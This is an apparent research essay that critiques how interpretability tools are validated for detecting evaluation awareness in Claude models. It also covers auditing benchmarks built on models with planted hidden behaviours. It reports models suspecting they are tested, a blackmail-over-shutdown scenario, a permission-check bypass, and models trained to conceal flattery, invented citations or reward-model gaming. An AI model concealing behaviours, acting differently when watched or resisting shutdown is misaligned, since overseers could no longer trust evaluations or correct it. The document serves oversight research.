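| 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% | 72% |

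Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is arbitrary. It also conflicts with their advice to give more weight to claims that recur across tokens, which they found more likely to be true. Requiring two positive explanations would remove most isolated false alarms but would also miss more real cases. It would help less if one misleading passage caused several false positives.

### Checking whether the measurement moves as expected

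Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they have no ground truth for test awareness, because the model's belief is unobservable. Instead, they vary how likely Opus 4.6 should be to suspect a test and check whether the NLA measurement changes accordingly.

The researchers first compared evaluations with real use. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion of being tested. Anthropic reports that the NLA flagged 16% of transcripts on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from employees using Claude Code, which the researchers treat as roughly the level of background noise.

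With 50 transcripts, the true background rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result of 6% or 8% on an evaluation would not be clearly above it. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified is much more convincing, especially alongside the rate of less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, which suggests that talk about tests can trigger a false alarm from the NLA or the grader even when the model doesn't suspect it is being tested.

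The researchers also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations at every layer while it worked. They computed this vector by subtracting the model's activations on a neutral prompt from its activations on a prompt saying it was being tested. Steering towards awareness raised the NLA measurement on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from awareness lowered it. The six included two sets of exam-style questions, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, on which the model never mentioned a test.

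Steering is weak evidence because it changes the activations that the NLA reads. Similarly, adding sugar to a blood sample and watching the glucose meter rise shows that the meter responds to sugar, but not whether it was right about the patient. The result from three other evaluations is more useful because steering away from awareness also reduced how often the model voiced suspicion, which is visible in the transcript without an NLA.

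The April system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar result. Anthropic suppressed three directions related to testing and monitoring in an early version of the model. The model voiced less suspicion and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with misuse. These directions therefore affect behaviour, but the result does not validate any particular NLA explanation.

For the remaining check, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The NLA measurement fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

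This is a fairer test than steering because the researchers changed only the text and let the target produce its own activations. The comparison with real use is also fairer than steering. But both change what the text looks like as well as how the model might interpret it.

### Suspecting a test or recognising its format

Šekrst and Geld argue that none of the three checks shows that the NLA is detecting a belief. If an activation represented only that a prompt was artificial, or that it looked like a benchmark question, the measurement would change in the same way.

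Some of the explanations the grader counted as awareness support this objection. One described a transcript as "Consistent with swebench task format", and another mentioned "a complex GPQA-style question". A model can recognise a style of question without concluding that anyone is testing it, since a student might have pasted in a practice problem. By contrast, "this is a safety evaluation context", from a blackmail test, comes much closer to stating a suspicion.

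Nguyen and colleagues reported in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) that probes could separate evaluation prompts from real ones in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes also correctly classified current safety tests as evaluations, which the researchers took as a sign that the tests already seem artificial to models.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on a smaller Llama model to distinguish evaluations from real use, with benchmark questions as the evaluations and ordinary chat as the real use. A language model then rewrote real users' requests in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluations. It classified almost none as evaluations when only their tone was changed to formal and academic, and it missed every conversational prompt from a test.

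When Devbunova balanced the formats in training, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2% and the probe recognised all the conversational test prompts. But those prompts all came from one dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset.

The 94.5% figure is an error rate only if the probe is judged on where the prompts came from. The model cannot see that a real user wrote the original request, and a question with four lettered options might well make it suspect a test. If it did, the probe correctly detected the model's belief even though it misclassified the prompt's origin. Without separate evidence of what the model believed, the result can count as either a failure or a success.

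One experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes closer to testing belief because it looks at what the model does. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA explanation so that it described a penalty for even numbers, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random direction.

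The result does not depend on how anyone reads an explanation, because whether a number is odd can be checked without the NLA's text. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but point out that it could represent the instructions rather than a belief about them. The effect is also fragile, since the researchers could not reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

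### A test where the model said more than the tool found

In Anthropic's blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. This was the only one of the 16 evaluations on which Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and the only one on which the NLA detected less awareness than the model had expressed.

This case matters because it provides rare evidence of awareness that does not come from the NLA. A model that writes that it suspects a test may not believe it, but its network must have represented the idea of a test somewhere when it wrote the statement. The NLA measurement still missed a substantial share of these cases.

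Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the missed awareness to sampling. A response can run to thousands of tokens, while the suspicion takes up only a sentence or two. If it occupies 40 tokens out of 4,000, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time. However, they also found no awareness in the explanations of tokens right next to the statement of suspicion, which more sampling would not fix.

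The measurement may have missed the suspicion because it was brief, because it was represented in a different layer, or because the verbaliser left it out in favour of something more useful for reconstruction. A low rate of measured awareness on another evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the model took the scenario for real.

### Agreement between related tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLA explanations with SAE features. They found strong general agreement, although it was hard to measure because the explanations make narrower claims than the feature labels.

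This agreement makes it less likely that the verbaliser is inventing its main themes, but it is much weaker evidence that the model suspects a test. The SAE and the NLA both learn by reconstructing the target's activations, and language models put both sets of results into words. If the activations represent only the exam format, the SAE could have a feature labelled "evaluation" and the NLA could write about an evaluation, and both would wrongly suggest that the model believes it is being tested.

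When the NLA and the SAE disagree, Anthropic does not always treat this as evidence against the NLA. In the case of the deleted test file, it trusted the NLA's account of a grader and treated the lack of a matching SAE feature as the SAE's failure. That may be right, but the comparison cannot reveal an NLA error if agreement supports the NLA and disagreement counts only against the SAE.

Anthropic also built a probe for test awareness in Mythos Preview, but it was noisy and correlated only weakly with the NLA's verdicts. The card presents four transcripts that both tools flagged, each among the top 5% of probe scores, and argues that joint flags give greater confidence. That is true if the tools make different mistakes, but some overlap would occur even between unrelated tools. If an NLA flags 290 of 1,000 transcripts, about 15 of those will be in the probe's top 5% by chance.

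The weak correlation may be due to the probe. Researchers usually build such probes by comparing activations on prompts that announce a test with activations on prompts that don't. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tried 36 combinations of wording around identical tasks. Across four sizes of one open model, changing only the wording of the real-use prompts moved the correlation between model size and measured awareness from +0.94 to −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores.

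Noël's models were small, so Anthropic's probe may be more stable. The same caution applies to the steering experiments, because the researchers also built the steering directions from contrasting prompts. Repeating the experiments with several differently worded pairs of prompts would show how much the results depend on the wording.

### False claims about the text and about the model

NLAs invented details about the text at a roughly constant rate during training. To see whether the reconstructor could be used to detect these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to identify which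 individual claims were true.

Šekrst and Geld see this as evidence that the reconstructor rewards claims for being close to the subject, whether or not they are true. If so, "this is a test" could survive training because it helps identify an artificial prompt. But all the deleted claims were about the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to claims about the model's thinking.

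The verbaliser could also report test awareness wrongly because it began as a copy of a model that is good at recognising tests. If an activation contains information about an engineer, an affair and a planned shutdown, the verbaliser might infer that the scenario is artificial, even if the target never did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser can infer more than the activation contains, but they suspect that seeing only one activation at a time limits this. More realistic prompts would remove clues for both the verbaliser and the target, so the realism edits cannot show which of them recognised the test.

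Researchers can measure an NLA's accuracy directly when they know the answer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this for the open model Qwen3-8B, using English essays by writers with nine different native languages and checking whether each explanation reveals the writer's native language. A good score would show that the NLA can extract facts the model has not stated, but nobody has a similar record of when a model suspected it was being tested.

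### What a rate of 29% means

In the key findings of its April card, Anthropic reports evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The detailed section shows that this figure depends on the choice of case. For this measurement, Anthropic applied the NLA to the colon after "Assistant" at the start of each model turn, instead of to 50 random tokens.

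| Case | Share with test awareness |
|---|---|
| A single turn | 7.6%, spoken or unspoken |
| A conversation as the model saw it | 28.7%, unspoken |
| A full investigation, which may contain several conversations | More than half, unspoken |

The middle row matches the headline. Anthropic notes that the last figure may be high partly because some investigations ended with an open discussion of the test. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous, and counting them as aware would more than double the rate for turns, to 17%.

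Choosing one kind of case does not turn the figure into a true rate. If *r* is the share of conversations flagged, and Se and Sp are the tool's sensitivity and specificity for conversations, the true share is:

true share = (*r* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 97%, a flagged share of 29% would mean that the model suspected a test in 55% of conversations. The estimate would fall to 15% if both were 80%, and to 6% with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 75%. Anthropic cannot choose between these estimates without a reference standard.

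It does have some evidence against the last possibility. In about 2,700 turns of real Claude Code use, the NLA flagged only seven (0.3%). At that rate, fewer than 3% of ten-turn conversations would have a false alarm. But ordinary coding is very different from scenarios about shutdowns and weapons, and Anthropic warns that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes conversations with real users.

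Anthropic judged that the 29% rate was low enough that, with its other evidence, it still had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour. This judgment relies on the absolute rate, which is the least reliable part of the measurement. Anthropic had not applied the method to earlier models, so it could not say whether 29% was high or low compared with them.

A month later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommended using NLA-measured awareness to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test. The evidence best supports such comparisons when the model, the NLA and the scoring rule stay the same. If a rewritten prompt halves the measured rate, it has probably removed something that looked like a test, whether or not the model consciously suspected one. This is useful for designing more realistic evaluations.

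Comparisons between models are harder because each model needs its own NLA. The NLAs for three Claude models had different training budgets, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating them as a controlled comparison. In June, Anthropic described test awareness as significant and sometimes unspoken in both Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Claiming that one was more aware than the other would also require evidence that the tools worked equally well on both.

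### A model trained to mark its suspicion

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing reference standard. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most discussion of tests and the symbol from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. A system prompt told the model that it belonged to this family.

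Whether the symbol appears depends on more than format. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions, but in only 0.1% when the system prompt also stated that this was not an evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers normally and 94% when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation.

The researchers then tested whether three kinds of tool could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They built the tools on the original model, so none had learned what the symbol meant. The table gives the best median AUC for each kind across four sets of prompts. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

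| Tool | Versions tested | Best median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 10 | 0.66 |
| Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words | 22 | 0.72 |
| Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations | 18 | 0.63 |

These results are poor, and they probably still overstate performance, because the researchers picked the best version and position using the same prompts they report results on. On one of the four sets, none of the three selected versions was clearly better than guessing. On another, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97, so a tool could score well there without detecting any suspicion.

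Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs, which might do better. The symbol also doesn't capture every kind of suspicion. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model remarked that a question looked like a test, but not where the original model suspected that someone was probing its behaviour. In a set of scenarios about AI agents turning against their employers, the original model expressed that second suspicion 13.5% of the time. The trained model used the symbol in 0.2% of its answers there, and in only 0.4% when the prompt stated outright that it was being evaluated. If the symbol were the standard for scoring, almost all of a tool's correct detections of suspicion in those scenarios would therefore count as false alarms.

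## Reference standards that do not depend on the tool

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark its own suspicion, which is one way to find out the truth about a model without relying on an interpretability tool. More generally, researchers can plant a behaviour by training, so that they know it is there, or edit a prompt and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. Both are much better than using a second tool that reads the same activations. But the output of the tool being tested can still affect the result if it influences how researchers grade the answers or which models they test.

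### Behaviours planted by training

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They taught the model to hide the behaviour either by training it on answers that did not reveal it or by using a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. Combining these methods gave four models for each behaviour.

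An AI auditor built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model checked whether any guess matched the planted behaviour. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 attempts per tool.

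The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. The tool had another language model write many fragments of raw text, then collected the target's continuations. It worked best on models that had learned from documents.

Tools that use the model's internals helped mainly on the 14 models that had learned from documents and had not received KTO training. On these, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the KTO-trained models, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. Steering the model towards honesty was the least useful, lowering overall success to 22.3%.

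This reference standard is independent of the tools. The grader compares the guesses with what the researchers planted, so an auditor gets no credit for citing a persuasive feature label if its guesses are wrong.

### No innocent models

Every model the auditor investigated had a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used the unmodified Llama model as a baseline for how often each behaviour occurs without extra training, but they did not run the auditor on it. The success rates are therefore sensitivities, and nobody knows how often the auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model without one.

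The ten guesses make this gap more serious, because an auditor succeeds if one guess is right, even if the other nine are wrong. If it knew the list of 14 behaviours and picked ten at random, it would succeed 71% of the time without looking at the model. The real auditor did not know the list, but flattery is an obvious guess about any chatbot. Running the same auditor on unmodified Llama would show how often its ten guesses include flattery anyway.

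Some tools seem likely to cause false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on false leads. If a model had no hidden behavior, the auditor might well include such a confession in the report.

For a fair comparison, the models that weren't trained to misbehave would also need some extra training. Otherwise, a tool could tell the two groups apart by detecting the extra training rather than the misbehaviour. The researchers mixed 3,000 ordinary conversations into the training of the models that learned from examples, so a model trained only on those conversations would be a good control.

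A model can also have unusual behaviours that nobody meant to plant. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked the auditor's transcripts, they found that some models continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the sampled transcripts, almost all from KTO-trained models. A mistake in the training data had caused it, so they corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Before the fix, an auditor would have got no credit for correctly reporting this behaviour.

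### Models used to develop the tools

Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of the 56 models to develop their tools. For example, they chose the steering strength and the threshold for filtering SAE features based on what worked best on these models. They then included the same 12 models in the main results, which is a form of circular selection.

None of the 12 models had KTO training, and six of them are among the 14 models on which the internal tools helped most. One of the six, a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, is the main success for SAEs. The auditor identified its behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 of 16 with an SAE, and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. This model alone adds nearly 6 points to the oracle's average across the 14 models.

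Circular selection probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. The other 6 development models had learned from example conversations, and the internal tools made almost no difference on that group. Still, reporting the development models separately would be better. Excluding all 12 would leave 44 models, but some of those share a behaviour with a development model, so a stricter test would use only the 32 models whose behaviours played no part in development.

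### Measuring whether an edit changes the behaviour

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for unusual behaviour in models' answers to real users' prompts and tested its causes by editing the prompts.

When Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), it wrongly treated "max" as the upper limit of the numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 answers. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b" and the rest of the code was left unchanged, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The parameter names caused the mistake, and anyone can check this by running the two prompts again.

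An automated system called CHIVE does this for thousands of behaviours:

1. It collects 30 answers to each prompt, and a language model picks out an unexpected behaviour.
2. The same model writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour. The question then stays fixed.
3. An AI investigator makes roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, each meant to test a possible cause, and collects 30 new answers for each.
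4. A separate language model applies the fixed question to every answer, which gives the rate of the behaviour before and after each edit.

An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moves by 15 or less. Karvonen and colleagues leave out the edits in between. They use only the measured changes as the reference standard, not the investigator's explanations of each behaviour, because many of those explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

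Chance would rarely produce such a large change. If the true rate is 50% both before and after an edit, two sets of 30 answers will differ by at least 50 points only about once in 10,000 comparisons. With sets of 10 answers, this happens about 4% of the time. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses CHIVE with 10 answers per prompt to produce training data, so those labels are somewhat less reliable.

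Picking the most informative edits from each investigation could still favour lucky results. To guard against this, Karvonen and colleagues have an agent repeat each edit from a written description, and they keep only the edits that give the same result, which about 90% do. The model that writes the description isn't told whether the edit worked, so its wording can't reveal that to the agent.

### What the tools added

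Karvonen and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. They gave it the transcript and a description of the edit and, in some conditions, access to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. They repeated the test with models from two other companies, partly because Claude models had helped to create the questions. The table shows the AUC for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts.

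| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools did not help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either.

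They did change individual predictions. With the NLA, Opus correctly recognised fewer of the edits that changed the behaviour (63%, down from 73%) and more of those that did not (81%, up from 74%), so sensitivity fell and specificity rose. The NLA usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but in a sample of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, it described one as causing the other for only 3.

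One misleading explanation concerned a request about goals set by streamers on Twitch, a video site. The user had not named a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. When that setting changed, Gemma stopped using the name. The NLA's text mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of one.

Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read activations. A tool that could steer the model or edit its prompt might run the experiment that supplies the answer, so its success would be weak evidence that it explains behaviour well.

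These labels show what caused an answer but not what the model believed while writing it, so the test is only a partial substitute for the cases where companies most want interpretability. The researchers' summary, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, notes that most of the behaviours were fairly simple. One of the researchers argues there that the tools are most likely to help where experiments on behaviour are hard. For instance, it would be difficult to build a realistic test in which a model had the chance to kill someone.

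But claims about a model's beliefs often imply claims about causes. The summary gives the example of a claim that a model regarded its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it thought the bypass was wrong, and the tools did not help answer questions of that kind. The summary recommends treating causal claims based on tool outputs as suggestive evidence only.

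### When the tool's evidence counts towards success

Planting a behaviour gives researchers a known answer, but they must still decide what counts as finding it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA auditing contest on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its hidden motivation was to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the automated scorers used in training. It had learned about reward models' supposed biases from invented documents describing an Oxford study. An auditor won if its report established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

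The researchers started with a grading prompt from an earlier contest. It gave too little credit to reports whose evidence came from the model's internals instead of its training data, so they added a clause to credit such evidence. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the prompt until the AI grader agreed with them. They then made no further changes to the prompt and used it to grade every attempt.

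Their reason for the change is fair. An auditor that reaches the correct conclusion should not lose because it used the NLA instead of searching the training data. Freezing the grader was also good practice. The clause did not guarantee success for every tool that reads activations, since SAE evidence could also qualify and SAEs did not reliably help.

However, the clause makes the NLA's output part of the test of success. One way to succeed is to find internal evidence that the model labels its own behaviour as a reward-model bias. An NLA explanation that mentions "known reward model biases" supplies that evidence almost word for word, whereas an SAE feature for chocolate in recipes does not. If such text convinces the grader too easily, the NLA will benefit more than the other tools.

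Agreement on the 22 reports does not rule this out, because the researchers had adjusted the grader to agree on those same reports. Even perfect agreement on 22 new reports would be compatible with an error rate of up to 13%. That is about as high as the auditor's 12% to 15% success rate when it had an NLA but no access to the training data. With neither the NLA nor the training data, the auditor won less than 3% of the time, so the grader can't have been giving many false wins to reports of every kind. It could still have given them to reports that quote the NLA.

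Researchers could check this by removing the evidence from each report and asking a grader only whether the conclusion matches the planted motivation, as in AuditBench. They could also publish the results under both the old and the new grading prompts. If the NLA's advantage remained in both checks, the added clause would not matter much.

Even then, a win would not prove that the NLA got the motivation from the activations. The NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained information about the fictional Oxford study, and its output might mention the study for that reason alone. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary version of Haiku 3.5 would show how often its output mentions reward-model bias when the target has no such motivation. The source of the hint may not matter to an auditor looking for leads, but it matters for a claim about how accurately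 NLAs read activations.

### Choosing realistic test models

The choice of models can also favour or penalise a tool. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that a model with a planted behaviour should otherwise resemble a normal one. They measure its general knowledge and conversation quality, and compare its written reasoning with the original model's. They also check whether its activations look natural, using an interpretability method.

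This last measure uses the average difference between the activations of the planted-behaviour model and the original on ordinary web text. A method called Patchscopes turns the difference into words, and a language model counts how many relate to the planted behaviour. A low count is taken to mean that the activations are natural. Two models trained on documents about false baking techniques did badly, with 22.5% and 25.2% of the words related to the behaviour.

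Removing such models would make a test more realistic, but it would also remove models whose behaviour is easy to read from activations. Suppose a team has 40 models, 20 of which have obvious traces in their activations. An internal tool identifies 16 of those 20 and 4 of the others, while a chat-based tool identifies half of each group, so both have a success rate of 50%. If the team removes 15 of the models with obvious traces, and the remaining 5 are typical of that group, the internal tool will identify 8 of 25, or 32%, while the chat-based tool will stay at about 50%.

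Wang and colleagues found that their measures of realism correlate with how well some tools work, but not in the way this example suggests. They examined 19 small models with harmless planted quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic is military. The table shows the correlations for activation oracles and for the logit lens, which translates activations directly into likely words.

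| Measure of realism | Logit lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | +0.76 | −0.31 |
| Quality of conversation | +0.61 | −0.20 |
| Natural written reasoning | +0.58 | −0.17 |
| Natural activations | +0.01 | −0.23 |

Only the first three correlations for the logit lens are statistically significant. They suggest that keeping only the more capable models would make the logit lens look better, without a similar benefit for activation oracles. The figure of +0.01 is weak evidence that screening on natural activations is harmless, because 14 of the 19 models had almost no related words and so barely differed on this measure.

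Wang and colleagues caution that these links are correlational. Most of the pattern seems to come from the training method, since models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers were both more capable and easier to read with the logit lens. In another set of 80 models, the more capable ones also seemed easier to audit, but this was true even for an auditor that used no tool and saw only ten of each model's decisions. This is probably because some models had simpler hidden rules, which were easier to guess and did less damage during training.

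The direction of the effect can change with the behaviour. Wang and colleagues also trained medical models with biases about race, gender or age, and read their activations with the Jacobian Lens. The lens revealed more about racial bias in models with better medical knowledge (+0.49), but less about gender bias in models that were better at conversation (−0.40). A team therefore could not correct for screening with one general adjustment.

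All 163 medical models audited in this study were biased. The auditor could answer "clean", but that answer was never right, so the study does not measure false alarms either.

Realism is still worth pursuing. The original versions of the 80 models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so asking one to explain a decision could produce nothing. This makes questioning look less useful than it would be with a normal model. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that tools did well in earlier contests partly because planted behaviours, unlike natural ones, show up as concepts unrelated to the prompt. A team could therefore choose its training method for realism before testing any tools, then report each tool's results both for all the models and for the realistic ones.

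### Keeping the tool out of the reference

The company with the "deception" feature should write down what counts as deception in its transcripts before anyone looks at the feature's output, just as CHIVE fixes its question in advance. The definition should cover unclear cases, such as a model that reports success despite two warnings in the log. Otherwise, someone who knows the feature was active may decide those cases in the feature's favour.

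Reviewers should receive flagged and unflagged transcripts in random order, without the feature's activations or its label. They may still work out which transcripts were flagged if most of those come from coding tasks and most of the unflagged ones come from casual chat. The company can test this by asking reviewers to guess which transcripts the feature flagged. It should look at their guesses on transcripts they judged honest, because a working feature flags deceptive transcripts more often, so reviewers could guess those from the content.

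A judge that knows the right answer can cause a similar error. While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues told a language model what behaviour they had planted and asked whether each tool's output was strong evidence for it. This was an easy way to compare versions of a tool, but the judge may find hints that an auditor would never notice. Showing the judge the same output and naming a behaviour that was not planted would reveal how often it finds strong evidence for something that isn't there.

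To avoid circular selection, the company should also keep some transcripts, from different tasks, away from everyone who chooses the feature or sets its threshold.

Finally, the company should report separately what reviewers conclude from the transcript alone and what they conclude after seeing the tool's output. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* points out that most case studies in system cards lack this comparison, so readers generally can't tell how much the tool added.

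Models can sometimes guess the cause of a behaviour without the tool. Karvonen and colleagues took four case studies in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, including a model that answered an English prompt in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, both models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts, and usually in all 10. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, so they may have given unintended hints.

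### Diagnosis and accuracy

A serious objection to leaving out the tool's evidence is that excluding the best evidence makes the reference standard worse. If a deception leaves no trace in the text, reviewers who see only the text will miss it, and the evaluation will count the feature's correct detection as a false alarm.

The objection is right about diagnosis. When the company has to decide what happened in a particular transcript, or whether a model is safe to release, it should use all the evidence it has. A doctor treating a patient would not ignore a blood test because someone was studying its accuracy. But the people running that study should not use the blood test to decide which patients had the disease.

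The two tasks are connected because a good diagnosis depends on how much each piece of evidence can be trusted. Of the feature's 610 flags, 120 are correct, so the odds that a flagged transcript is deceptive are about 1 to 4. Suppose the company reruns a flagged conversation and asks about the warnings, and the model gives an evasive answer that is ten times as likely if the model was being deceptive than if it wasn't. If this evidence is independent of the feature, the odds of deception rise to about 2.4 to 1, or a 71% chance.

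Suppose the company had used the feature itself to label the ambiguous transcripts when measuring the feature's accuracy, which made 360 of the 610 flags look correct. The same evasive answer would then bring the apparent chance of deception to 94%, and the company would be far too confident.

A weaker reference can also give a better estimate of sensitivity than a stronger one that includes the tool. Suppose reviewers who read only the text recognise 120 of the 200 deceptive transcripts and never label an honest one deceptive. If the feature flags the deceptive transcripts they miss at the same rate as those they recognise, it flags 72 of the 120. Its measured sensitivity is 60%, which is correct, and its measured specificity is 94.6% instead of the true 95%. If the company also counted every flagged transcript as deceptive, the reference would include 168 of the 200 deceptive transcripts,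 but the feature's sensitivity would appear to be 93%.

The weaker reference makes the feature's positive predictive value appear to be 12% instead of 20%, because 48 correct flags count as false alarms. It will also make the measured sensitivity too low if the feature is especially good at catching the deceptions that reviewers miss. Putting the feature back into the reference would not fix this, because its false alarms would then count as real cases. The company would do better to test the feature on planted deceptions that leave no trace in the text, because it would already know which cases are deceptive.
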